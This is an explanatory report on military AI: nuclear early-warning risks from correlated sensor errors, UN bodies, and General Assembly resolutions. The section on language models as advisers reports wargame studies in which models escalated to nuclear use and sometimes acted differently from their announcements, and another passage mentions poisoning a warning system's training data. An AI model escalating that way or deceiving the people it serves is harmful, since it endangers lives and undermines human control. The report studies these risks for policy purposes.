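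|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Alarms from two independent sensors | 98 | 1 | 99% |
| Two alarms, the second merely repeating the first | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Alarms from two sensors that share 1% of their false alarms | 98 | 101 | 49% |

A second alarm makes a warning more credible if it comes from an independent sensor, because two independent sensors will rarely be wrong at the same moment. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, the chance that both are wrong at once is 1 in 100 million. But if both alarms come from the same faulty model, the second adds no information.

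The last row is probably closest to real life. The two sensors are almost independent, but one false alarm in a hundred has a cause that affects both, such as a software error. This small overlap lowers the chance that an attack is real from 99% to about 50%.

AI that merges sensor data could introduce the same error into warnings that are meant to be independent. A satellite and a radar work on different physical principles, so the same error seldom affects both. If one model filters both signals, a flaw in the model could produce two alarms that appear to confirm each other. Two separate models could have the same weakness if their developers trained them on the same simulated attacks. The danger grows if the system combines the evidence into a single figure, such as a 97% probability of attack, because the duty officer can't see how many independent pieces of evidence support it.

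According to Su and colleagues, the US government says its procedure relies on warning information from multiple independent sensors. Processing the sensors' data with shared software could weaken that protection even if no sensor is removed. To preserve it, designers would have to keep at least one sensor's data out of the common model and show officers each sensor's report separately. However, requiring two alarms raises the share of missed attacks in the invented system from 1% to about 2%.

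The result also depends heavily on how likely an attack seemed before the alarm. In a severe crisis, officers might put that chance at one in a thousand instead of one in a million, and a single alarm would then raise it to 91%. Intelligence software therefore matters as much as the sensors. If its errors led a government to believe that its enemy was preparing to strike, the government would find the next false alarm convincing.

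### Language models as advisers

Su and colleagues think that the lack of real data will lead states to use large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text, including books about past crises. This seems more plausible for giving advice than for interpreting radar data. Two studies from 2026 tested how such models make decisions in fictional nuclear crises, but neither tested a real command system.

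In *AI Arms and Influence*, a study from King's College London, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair met six times and each model played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, a model described the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The two sides moved at the same time, and their 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

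At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear strike. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times in the simulations. Gemini chose it deliberately once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of a rule that simulated accidents by sometimes replacing a nuclear action with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action both times, although one of those actions was already an expanded campaign of nuclear strikes.

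Deadlines seemed to make a large difference. GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in open-ended games, but did so in every game with a deadline. The deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of other details in those scenarios. The finding still matters for testing, because a real missile warning leaves only minutes to decide, and a model that rarely used nuclear weapons in tests without a deadline might behave differently under that pressure.

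The rules of the game probably account for some of the aggression. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a side that gained enough territory won. Civilian deaths did not affect the result. The instructions also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, dramatic and willing to take risks, so some of the bluster came from playing that role. Payne replies that the models kept their distinct styles whichever leader they played. This suggests that the roles do not explain the differences between the models, but it does not show that any of them would escalate as readily under other rules. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and the companies have since released newer models.

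In a much larger test, models escalated less. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, tested eight models on 151 scenarios. About half concerned escalation, with each of the nine nuclear-armed states in turn as the decision-maker. The models chose from five answers, ranging from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons. They answered every question five times, giving about 380,000 answers in all. Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers on escalation. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

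Part of the large gap between these figures and Payne's arises because Payne's are shares of games, while these are shares of single answers. Payne's games contained about 31 choices each. If a player had a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons at each choice, and the choices were independent, nuclear use would occur in almost half of the games. The rest of the gap may come from the rules, or from the presence of an opponent who retaliates.

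The models' inconsistency is perhaps the more practical problem for a government that wants advice. Jensen and colleagues found that all five answers to the same question agreed in only 43% of the escalation cases. In 24%, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some answers and something milder in others. The models also chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (10%). Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine.

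The multiple-choice format did not let the models ask for more information, consult allies or send a private message, steps a sensible adviser might well suggest first. Jensen and colleagues also had no answers from human experts to the same questions, so readers cannot tell from their figures whether the models are more warlike than people.

### Pressure from outside nuclear command

A government might keep AI out of its nuclear command entirely and still face a greater risk because of the AI in other forces.

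Deterrence depends on the ability to strike back after an attack, so states hide some of their weapons in submarines and on mobile launchers. AI could help an enemy find them by detecting faint patterns in sonar recordings or searching satellite images for a particular kind of lorry. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The report warns that AI and better sensors threaten US submarines, and proposes missiles on road-mobile launchers as a backup. Yet researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing report that China and Russia increasingly worry about American technology for tracking such launchers.

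Destroying a whole force in this way would be very difficult. An attacker with a 90% chance of finding each of ten submarines would find all ten only about a third of the time, if the searches were independent, and a single surviving submarine could carry dozens of warheads. But long before the technology works, a government that fears its weapons are exposed might build more of them, adopt launch on warning or, in a crisis, fire first.

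Conventional weapons can also threaten nuclear forces. During the conflict of May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistani targets including Nur Khan air base, which is near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues, citing a Pakistani research centre, report that the missiles had AI-based guidance. The time pressure came mainly from the missile's speed and the short distance, which would have been the same without AI. But Pakistan now has a strong incentive to automate its response, because 30 seconds is too short for a committee to meet.

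Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, used AI-guided drones in 2024 and 2025 to damage Russian early-warning radars and strategic bombers. Ukraine considered the bombers legitimate targets because Russia uses them to fire conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities. But losing a radar could leave Russian officers with one source of evidence of an incoming missile attack instead of two. Russia's doctrine allows a nuclear response to some conventional attacks, as do North Korea's doctrine and the 2018 version of US doctrine.

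Cyber attacks create a similar ambiguity. AI can help attackers find weaknesses in computer networks faster, and Su and colleagues describe the risk that spies might break into nuclear command systems only to gather intelligence. The defenders could hardly tell whether the intruders wanted to read messages or block a launch order. Many military networks serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so an attack aimed at conventional forces could look like preparation for a nuclear strike. An attacker could also corrupt a warning system's training data, and the error might not show until a crisis.

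Disinformation can influence the people involved in a nuclear decision. Fake videos made with AI spread widely during the conflict between India and Pakistan, though there is no evidence that they brought either country closer to using nuclear weapons. A convincing video of missile units leaving their bases could still make an attack seem more likely to the officers who interpret the next alarm.

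### What is known about actual use

All nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their nuclear forces and investing in military AI, according to SIPRI (2025). It is much harder to find out where these efforts overlap. Saalman surveyed China, India and the United States, using official documents along with technical, media and industry reports.

For China, the survey lists AI for guiding the DF-26 missile, for improving awareness and decision-making in radars, early-warning platforms and bombers, and for satellite imaging and simulation. The Indian examples are less directly related to a launch decision and include AI for producing nuclear-capable missiles, such as the Agni and the Prithvi, and for managing warship machinery. The American list is the longest and includes diagnostics for nuclear command equipment, maintenance of B-52 bombers and management of the warhead stockpile. The US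 national laboratories also use models from OpenAI.

The length of each list is a poor measure of how much AI a country uses. The United States publishes far more than the other two, so it has more entries, and secret programmes would not appear. Saalman writes only that AI "may have been" integrated into some of the American systems. Manufacturers also like to advertise their products as intelligent. Several of the systems, such as the F-35 fighter, have mainly conventional roles.

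Most of the listed uses would cause little concern. Software that predicts when a bomber's engine needs repair, for example, may well make the force safer. The Chinese radars and early-warning platforms deserve more attention. Four months before the new survey, Su and colleagues (including Saalman) had written that nobody had yet directly linked AI to the warning systems needed for launch on warning. The survey's summary does not settle whether that has changed, because AI in a radar could mean a filter that removes the echoes of birds or a program that alerts officers that an attack has begun.

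### Could AI make a mistaken launch less likely?

Some Chinese scholars have argued that AI could make nuclear war less likely. According to Saalman, a 2018 Tsinghua University report said that nuclear-armed states distrust each other and have to guess at each other's intentions, so better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information. In 2022, an academic at Dalian Maritime University argued that AI could make early warning more reliable and help states check compliance with arms control agreements.

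The argument that AI could improve early warning is strong. If AI cut false alarms in the hypothetical system by 90%, the chance that any given alarm meant an attack would rise from 1% to about 9%. More importantly, there would be far fewer false alarms requiring someone to be as level-headed as Petrov.

A state could safely test the new model's false alarm rate by running it alongside the existing system for several years without showing its output to commanders. About 30,000 assessments in a row without a false alarm would be good evidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, at least in peacetime. The test could not show how the model would perform in a crisis, when enemies jam radars and move their forces in unusual ways. It also could not measure how many attacks the model would miss, because there would be none to detect.

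Better reconnaissance is a more doubtful benefit, because satellite images that reassure a state that its neighbour's missiles are still in their garrison also show where to strike them. The European Leadership Network's *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (2025) makes the general point that many of the risks and benefits come from the same technical properties and are hard to separate.

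*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Decision-Making* (2026), published by the news agency IPS, reports that the United Nations considers AI in nuclear command an unacceptable risk. This makes more sense as a warning about systems that shape what leaders believe during a crisis than as a literal rule, which would forbid even software that predicts when a radio will break down.

States may also become less reluctant to delegate the launch itself. Payne mentions experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that a nuclear threat can be more credible when an automated system would carry it out, because people have less power to stop it. A government that feared a surprise attack on its leaders might find such a system attractive. Karakaev did not rule out automation on principle. He said that the AI now entering his forces, even for routine tasks, had not yet been "fully studied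 and worked out", an objection that further research could remove.

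## What research and training do UN bodies provide?

UN bodies publish studies of military AI, hold conferences and train officials. None of them can inspect a military system, so they work from public documents and what governments and companies choose to tell them. UNIDIR, the research institute in Geneva, does most of the UN's research on the subject. UNODA, the Secretariat's disarmament department, trains diplomats and students. Several expert panels also report to the Secretary-General or the General Assembly.

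### UNIDIR's road map

In July 2025 UNIDIR published a ten-step plan for governing military AI. Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications for International Peace*, first ask what counts as military. They found no single answer, because armed forces do different jobs in different countries. Some governments use soldiers only for combat, while others also have them guard borders or deliver medical supplies. The plan therefore sorts operations into four kinds:

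- armed conflict, whether between states or within one
- other operations that require force, such as counter-piracy and counter-terrorism
- support for national security, such as helping the police or guarding borders
- assistance, such as disaster relief, evacuations and peace operations

The category can change which law applies. Suppose soldiers use a drone with image-recognition software to look for armed smugglers near a border. While they are helping the police, human rights law lets them kill only as a last resort to protect life. If the violence grows into an armed conflict, the laws of war may allow them to attack enemy fighters who pose no immediate threat. A correct match by the same software may therefore justify an attack only in the second case. Persi Paoli and colleagues acknowledge that one operation can fall into either category, and doubt that the distinction is practical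 for anything beyond legal assessment.

| Step | Who acts | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. UN process | UN member states | Hold regular talks on all military AI and agree on principles, then perhaps voluntary norms |
| 2. Regional talks | Bodies such as the African Union | Write guidelines that suit local conditions |
| 3. Talks between regions | Regional bodies in partnership | Compare lessons |
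| 4. National strategy | Governments | Decide which uses of AI to pursue or avoid |
| 5. Review bodies | Governments | Check systems during development and again before use |
| 6. Transparency and accountability | Governments and defence organisations | Keep logs, report malfunctions and investigate accidents |
| 7. Data | Defence organisations and regulators | Verify, update and protect data |
| 8. Life-cycle management | Defence organisations and contractors | Test, monitor and safely retire systems |
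| 9. Training | Defence organisations, companies and universities | Teach personnel what a system can do and how it performed in tests |
| 10. Operating rules | Armed forces' leaders | Revise doctrine and rules of engagement so that responsibility stays clear |

Step 1 includes confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce mistrust. States could notify each other of exercises that use AI, which might have helped in the invented border crisis described earlier, where software misclassified a yearly exercise as preparations to attack. States could also report accidents and near misses so that others can learn from them. This would be valuable but hard to achieve. Nine months after the Minab school strike, the Pentagon had not released its own inquiry, and it would be even less likely to share such findings with rivals.

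The advice on testing is more immediately useful. A system that works in the desert may fail in snow, so a state that buys one from an ally cannot rely on the ally's test results alone.

The road map's main weakness is that it sets no limits an outsider could check, such as a maximum error rate or a minimum time for reviewing a target. An army could follow all ten steps and still give its officers one minute to review each target. Persi Paoli and colleagues want flexible rules that states with very different armed forces can accept, and they note that voluntary principles would not stop states from negotiating binding treaties on particular uses. The road map is a good checklist for a defence ministry with no AI policy, but it would do much less to restrain an army that already has lawyers, review boards and a strategy.

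States carried out a small part of step 1 when they met in Geneva in June 2026. Little of this can be credited to the road map, because Guterres had recommended a UN process a month before the road map came out.

### The roundtable, the guidelines and the conference

UNIDIR and Microsoft launched the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE) in Bellagio, Italy, in March 2024, and South Korea has also supported it. UNIDIR's *RAISE* publicly lists 26 members, including researchers from Tsinghua University and Russia's Diplomatic Academy, a policy adviser from the ICRC, and employees of Microsoft and Hitachi. Having a Russian member is an advantage over the REAIM summits, which did not invite Russia. But members do not speak for their governments, and only two list a ministry as their employer (the Dutch foreign ministry and Kenya's defence ministry). No listed member works for Palantir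 or Anthropic, whose products feature in the reports about Iran, but some members have chosen not to be listed.

RAISE's main product is UNIDIR's policy brief *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2024), written for that year's REAIM summit in Seoul. The group chose six themes, including data practices, trust-building and the "human element". UNIDIR and Microsoft led a discussion of the same themes at the summit.

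UNIDIR published its *Draft Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI* (2024), which cover security and defence, a month later. They are meant for officials writing such a strategy and begin with procedure, including how to define its objectives. The United Nations cites the guidelines in its yearly science survey when it reports that a growing number of states have adopted strategies. This shows that UN staff use the guidelines, but not that any government used them to write its strategy.

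UNIDIR also gathers views from regional consultations. In 2024 the Netherlands and South Korea organised consultations in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi, Santiago and online with policymakers, lawyers, engineers and members of the armed forces, and UNIDIR published an analysis of them. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026) reports on the 2025 round, in a study paid for by South Korea and Spain, the host of the third REAIM summit. Such meetings can reach governments that rarely send written submissions.

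The Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics is RAISE's public event. UNIDIR held the first in Geneva in March 2025 and the second on 18 and 19 June 2026, immediately after the states' talks, so diplomats could stay for it. Digital Watch's *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2026* lists soldiers, researchers, companies and campaign groups among the participants. UNIDIR planned demonstrations of new technology and panels on deepfakes, cyber threats and human oversight. The conference takes no decisions for states. It is probably most useful for letting diplomats question engineers directly. At a UNIDIR event in 2025, for example, one speaker said that making AI systems go wrong was "not as difficult as people sometimes think", according to Global Issues' *AI’s ‘Oppenheimer moment’* (2025).

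### The Centre of Excellence

UNIDIR opened its Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security on 17 June 2026, the last day of the states' talks. The centre brings together the institute's existing work on AI, and the eight team members UNIDIR lists for it belong to the Security and Technology Programme. An advisory council provides expertise, and governments, companies, academics and campaign groups can join an open forum.

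In UNIDIR's *A new home for AI governance* (2026), the institute's director, Robin Geiss, said many people were working on AI governance, but in separate communities that rarely connected. He wanted better coordination but did not expect a single set of rules. The centre's first research topics include agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) and the spread of military AI to new users. It also plans further guidance for national strategies and a lexicon of AI security terms.

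A lexicon would help diplomats who misunderstand each other, but many of their disputes have another cause. Bruun and colleagues attribute the arguments over how to define autonomous weapons to states' interests in how much a future instrument would cover. A clear definition of "lethal" will not change the position of a government that wants to keep the word in order to narrow the rules.

Switzerland and Pakistan hosted a briefing with UNIDIR before the launch, and the invitation to the evening reception listed speeches by a Swiss state secretary and some of the centre's "founding partners". In early 2026, Czechia, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and Microsoft supported the programme that employs the centre's staff. In December 2026 the centre was less than six months old, so it was too early to judge its effect on governments.

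### What UNODA teaches

UNODA runs the UN disarmament fellowship, which has trained young diplomats since the late 1970s. AI is only one of the many disarmament subjects it covers. UNODA and SIPRI have also held EU-funded workshops on responsible innovation for engineering and computer science students. A student who writes software to help delivery robots recognise pedestrians, for example, may never have considered that an armed group could use it to find people to attack.

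UNODA published a paper for officials by Unal and Richard (2024), in *Governance of artificial intelligence in the military domain*, which covers decision-support tools as well as weapons. UNIDIR trained government officials, staff of international organisations, companies and members of the public between June 2024 and May 2026, according to its *Contribution by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* to a UN report on disarmament education.

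Arguello (2026), the head of an Argentine security foundation, thinks generic training and workshops are not enough. She wants states to build practical skills, such as evaluating a system before buying it, and to know who controls each decision and what evidence is available. Her objection is sound, because attendance figures cannot show whether a course works. A better test would be to give trained and untrained officers the same ten recommendations, two of them wrong, and compare how many errors each group catches.

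### The Secretary-General's yearly survey

UNODA also helps to inform diplomats through the Secretary-General's yearly survey of military technology. Only about two of the 17 pages in the 2025 edition (A/80/237) cover AI and autonomy. The rest cover subjects such as drones, biology, space and materials, and AI comes up in several of them. For instance, AI tools might reduce the expertise needed to develop a biological weapon.

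Autonomy is spreading partly because armies increasingly jam the radio links between drones and their operators. Developers respond by adding AI so that drones depend less on those links. This makes human control harder to maintain, because an operator who has lost contact with a drone cannot call it back. States at war would probably resist a rule requiring a constant link, because it would remove the military advantage that developers sought by adding AI.

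The survey does not rank the dangers or estimate how likely they are. It serves mostly as a common reference for diplomats without a technical background. UNODA (2026) cited it at the opening of the Disarmament Commission's April 2026 session to argue that technology was changing conflict faster than governments could adapt their rules.

### The Advisory Board and the Human Rights Council

The Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters is a group of experts and former officials who advise the Secretary-General. UNODA's *Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026) lists as members Federica Mogherini, formerly the EU's foreign policy chief; Dai Huaicheng of the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association; and Karim Haggag, SIPRI's director.

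The United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2025) (A/80/240) covers two years in which the Board considered how technology might affect international security by 2045. The Board heard from AI and nuclear specialists, including researchers at the Chinese and Russian academies of sciences. Its most distinctive warning was that the belief that technology can solve every military problem could encourage an arms race and lead armies to use systems they had not tested properly. It also feared that states would go to war more readily if autonomous weapons spared their own soldiers.

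The Board was "alarmed" at the idea of AI in nuclear command, mainly because leaders might have less time to decide. It also thought AI could help disarmament by searching satellite images for signs that a state was breaking a nuclear treaty, and that campaign groups could do the same with commercial images. These are the informed opinions of experienced people, and the Board ran no tests of its own. The Secretary-General has asked it to study confidence-building measures in 2026 and 2027 (United Nations, 2026), which may bring it closer to the first step of UNIDIR's road map.

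In October 2022 the Human Rights Council asked its own Advisory Committee, a different group of experts, to study what new military technologies mean for human rights. The study was due in September 2025. Afina and Persi Paoli (2025), in *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence*, note that the request covers more than AI but refers to algorithms, data sets and machine learning. A human rights study is useful because it can cover peacetime operations, such as the border patrol in the earlier example. The expert group in Geneva largely leaves such operations aside.

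### The scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue

On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies for AI in general. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who assess published research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments and others discuss policy. It was first held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The recurring themes were civilian, such as the gap between rich and poor countries and the protection of children. The next meeting is due in New York in May 2027.

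The founding resolution, 79/325, confines both bodies to the non-military domain. *The artificial intelligence we want*, from the UN's information centre in Brussels (UNRIC), describes the panel as an early warning system against threats including AI in autonomous weapons, but the resolution takes precedence.

The panel can still study properties of AI that matter to armies, such as how often language models invent facts or how easily an attacker can corrupt training data, because civilian researchers publish on both. Diplomats could then apply the findings to military systems, but the panel itself could not assess whether a language model is reliable enough to rank targets.

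The limit makes sense because states already have other forums for military AI, and one more would add to the strain on small delegations. Governments that refuse to discuss their weapons might also have blocked or declined to support a panel with a wider mandate. Even with the limit, the United States voted against the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026.

The main argument against the limit is that civilian and military AI use much of the same technology. Armies adapt civilian models, as in the reported use of Claude in Maven, and a supermarket's logistics software needs few changes before an army can use it to supply a brigade. Giacomo Persi Paoli of UNIDIR says that many of the most advanced methods for testing AI and managing its risks come from outside the security field. Separating civilian and security experts makes it harder for armies to learn those methods.

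The limit seems more sensible for the Dialogue than for the panel, because diplomats can take military questions to other meetings, but the UN has no scientific panel to answer technical questions about military AI. UNIDIR's centre fills part of that gap, but it has a much smaller team and no General Assembly mandate to assess the evidence on behalf of all states.

### The panel on the effects of nuclear war

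In December 2024, the General Assembly created another scientific panel, with 21 members, to study the effects of nuclear war, including those on climate, farming, public health and the world economy. It is due to report in 2027. Its mandate does not cover the causes of a war, such as a false alarm from a warning system, so the panel has no direct reason to examine AI in nuclear command. Its findings could still matter to the debate over AI, because the more harm a mistaken launch would do, the less risk of error states should accept. France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against creating the panel, although it only reviews science and makes no demands about their arsenals.

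### Secrecy, money and influence

Secrecy limits UN research most on the highest-stakes uses of AI, such as nuclear command. Persi Paoli and colleagues acknowledge that any detailed discussion of AI in nuclear command is partly speculative because the systems are complex and secret. UNIDIR can compare published doctrines, explain the law and interview officials about what they are willing to reveal, but it cannot find out how often a targeting system is wrong or how long officers spend checking its recommendations. The contractors may know, but they usually cannot share this without their customers' permission.

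UNIDIR also depends on voluntary contributions. It described its donors in 2023 as the largest and most diverse group in its history, but South Korea was the only non-European government that supported its technology programme in 2025 and early 2026. The Advisory Board, which also serves as UNIDIR's board of trustees, wants the UN's regular budget to pay a larger share of its funding. This would protect the institute if a few donors changed their priorities, and would make it harder for Russia or China to dismiss its work as a Western project.

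Microsoft's role raises a separate concern, because the company sells cloud computing to the Pentagon. But the road map says that a growing number of states want to clarify companies' liability for military AI, and it mentions contract law as one possible route. A supplier is unlikely to have wanted to draw attention to that subject. The Dutch and South Korean governments had more to gain from the road map, since its first step supports the kind of UN process they were promoting in the General Assembly. They may have funded UNIDIR because they already agreed with it.

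UNIDIR's work reaches the people who write UN texts. In April 2025 Yasmin Afina, one of its researchers, briefed an informal meeting of Security Council members. Earlier that year UNIDIR had written a note to help governments answer UNODA's request for views on military AI. Those answers went into Guterres's report, and the Government of the Netherlands' *UNGA 1C80*, a statement to the First Committee, says that the 2025 resolution builds on that report. The link between the report and the resolution is well documented, but nobody has shown that UNIDIR's note changed what any government wrote.

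Shared wording is also poor evidence of influence. RAISE recommended in September 2024 that states govern military AI over its whole life cycle, and the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject took the same approach three months later. But by Afina and Persi Paoli's own account, the expert group on autonomous weapons had already included the idea in its guiding principles, which states adopted in 2019. They also complain that UN reports rarely make clear how outside submissions influenced the final text.

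A researcher could test UNIDIR's influence by checking whether governments that attended its workshops later used more of its proposals than similar governments that did not attend. However, any difference may exist because the governments that chose to attend already agreed with the proposals.

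## What have the General Assembly and the Security Council done about military AI?

The General Assembly adopted resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025, and its First Committee approved another in autumn 2026. The first two led to a report and three days of talks, but set no limits on what armed forces may do. The Security Council has debated AI every year since 2023 and has set no limits either. Much of the argument at the UN has been about where to discuss the subject next and under which voting rule.

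### The resolution of 2024

The Netherlands and South Korea, which had each hosted a REAIM summit, jointly proposed resolution 79/239, and more than 60 states co-sponsored it. The Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI systems at every stage from design to retirement. It encouraged states to address the opportunities and dangers of military AI, and called on them to help developing countries by sharing good practices and lessons learned. States were free to decide how far to follow these requests. The firmest instruction was to the Secretary-General, who had to collect governments' views for the report he delivered in June 2025.

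In the First Committee, 165 states voted for the draft, including the United States. Only Russia and North Korea voted against it. Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia and Syria abstained, according to the United Nations.

UN pages give different dates for the full Assembly's adoption of the resolution. UNODA gives 24 December 2024, and the resolution's number supports that date. The Assembly numbers its resolutions roughly in the order it adopts them, and it adopted most of that year's First Committee texts on 2 December, including 79/62 on autonomous weapons. Resolution 79/239 must have come a good deal later.

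### What the 2025 resolution added

Resolution 80/58 built on the earlier text, mainly by adding three days of "informal exchanges" in Geneva in 2026, where states would discuss the Secretary-General's report, proposals for rules or principles, and next steps. The meeting was open to all member and observer states, the ICRC, academics, campaign groups and companies, but had no power to adopt anything. UNODA would then give the First Committee a written factual summary.

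The Dutch representative told the committee that some states were ready to move quickly while others were still working out national policies. The sponsors therefore wanted to go step by step and did not "presume a fixed endpoint". The committee's secretary estimated that the meeting would cost $77,600, made up of $65,700 for conference services, $9,500 for two officials' travel and $2,400 for a sound technician and recording operator. Because the UN was so short of cash, the secretary warned that even this amount might not be available.

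The First Committee approved the draft on 6 November 2025 by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association. A machine-made transcript of the meeting, UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), has the chair announcing 163 votes in favour, possibly because the software misheard him. The full Assembly adopted the text by 167 to 5, again with 5 abstentions, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it. Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. (UNODA dates the adoption to 1 December, while Klare gives 5 December. UNODA is the better authority here.)

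Before the committee voted on the whole draft, it voted separately on 14 of its paragraphs. These votes show what states disliked about the draft. The figures below come from the same machine-generated transcript.

| Subject of the paragraph | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| International law, including human rights law, applies (operative paragraph 1) | 144 | 1 | 12 |
| "Responsible" use of AI (preambular paragraph 3) | 148 | 2 | 7 |
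| Regional meetings and the REAIM summits (operative paragraph 4) | 149 | 0 | 7 |
| Involving campaign groups, academics and companies (operative paragraph 7) | 144 | 3 | 9 |
| Holding the Geneva talks (operative paragraph 9) | 148 | 3 | 6 |
| Length of the talks and who may attend (operative paragraph 10) | 143 | 4 | 7 |

The paragraph on human rights law drew the most abstentions. India voted for the resolution but abstained on this paragraph because it does not accept that human rights law creates obligations in armed conflict. It also thought the question lay outside the committee's subject. Iran called it premature to say that even the laws of war fully apply to AI, because states still understand so little about its effects.

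Russia also objected to almost everything else. It called "responsible use" a Western concept and said that its criteria, such as "human centered" and "trustworthy", do not exist in the laws of war. It thought the draft exaggerated the dangers of AI, and it complained that nobody had explained what status the summary of the Geneva talks would have or how states would approve it.

Some of the resolution's supporters also disliked the phrase "responsible use". Mexico voted in favour, but said that states had never had the chance to agree on what "responsible" means and that the sponsors had decided it in advance. It was also concerned about resistance to clear wording on human control. Egypt was among the countries that helped prepare the resolution, but it wanted stronger language on human control and did not want the benefits of AI treated as equal to the dangers.

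The resolution may have attracted so many votes because of the same omissions that drew these complaints. It left "responsible" undefined and said little about human control, so governments with very different ideas of both could support it.

### Why the United States changed its vote

The United States turned against a resolution that it had supported a year earlier, and the text does little to explain why. The main new element was a short meeting with no power to make decisions. The bigger change was Donald Trump's return to the presidency in January 2025.

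The American representative told the committee that the administration would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". The United States argued that the resolution risked leading to a system of global governance with central control over a critical technology and over American forces, which would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. It also rejected the resolution's references to human rights law. The Arms Control Association connects the vote with Trump's aim of winning a "race" for global dominance in AI, and with technology executives' claims that even mild international controls would hold their companies back.

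The United States was right that one meeting would lead to demands for another, since most of the states that came to Geneva in June 2026 wanted a permanent UN process. But it is much harder to see how that process would lead to control over American software, since the United States can ignore the General Assembly's recommendations. Washington might have more reason to worry that a series of lopsided votes would make some uses of AI look illegitimate, and that allies would then be reluctant to take part.

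The United States said it still welcomed discussions with other countries outside the UN. In 2023 it started the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary principles for governments to endorse. Just Security reports that the United States has since suspended its work on the declaration, which had attracted considerable support. The suspension makes its offer of talks outside the UN less convincing.

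### Three days in Geneva

The talks took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. UNODA's *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists 13 sessions over 18 hours. After general statements, the participants discussed terminology and current trends, then each stage of an AI system's life, from its earliest design through testing, use and sale to its removal from service. Other sessions covered the combination of AI with cyber, biological, chemical and nuclear technology, and help for countries with less expertise.

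One of the guiding questions for the first afternoon was "What is the 'military domain'?", a phrase that had already appeared in the titles of two resolutions. A 90-minute session covered both decision-support systems, the software behind many of the targeting concerns described earlier, and the use of force in general. Proposals for rules and principles had one hour, and next steps had two hours.

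UNODA had invited experts from the three largest military powers. Xiao Qian of China's Tsinghua University and Kerstin Vignard of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in the United States introduced the session on terminology. Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy spoke about current trends. Microsoft was the only large American technology company with a listed speaker. The Turkish defence company HAVELSAN and the Indian drone maker ideaForge also sent speakers.

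The United States government did not attend the meeting, but Russia and China did. *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism* reports that Israel and most of the big technology companies in the military market did not take an active part. The United States has spoken more openly than any other government about using AI to choose targets in a current war. Because it was absent, diplomats could discuss the Maven system used in Iran but could not ask the United States, its main user, how often the system had been wrong.

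India, a co-sponsor of the meeting, said that responsibility for using force "cannot be transferred to machines". According to NDTV, its ambassador, Charanjeet Singh, spent much of his speech on fairness. He wanted developing countries to have equal access to AI and feared that new rules would preserve the lead of countries that already have AI. India also presented a framework for trustworthy AI in defence, which covers reliability, safety, transparency, fairness and privacy. China used the absence of the United States to accuse it of supervising its AI companies too weakly.

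Klare reports that some participants suggested a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems, while others preferred a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, or just an exchange of information. Russia firmly opposed any binding measure.

A ban on AI in targeting would go much further than most proposals on autonomous weapons, because it would also cover software that only recommends targets. Maven would be illegal for any state that accepted the ban. Armed forces that already depend on such software would be unlikely to agree to give it up. The voluntary pledge would be easier to sign, but also easy to evade. An army could claim that AI had taken no part in the decision because an officer had approved every strike, even if the officer had looked at each target for only a few seconds.

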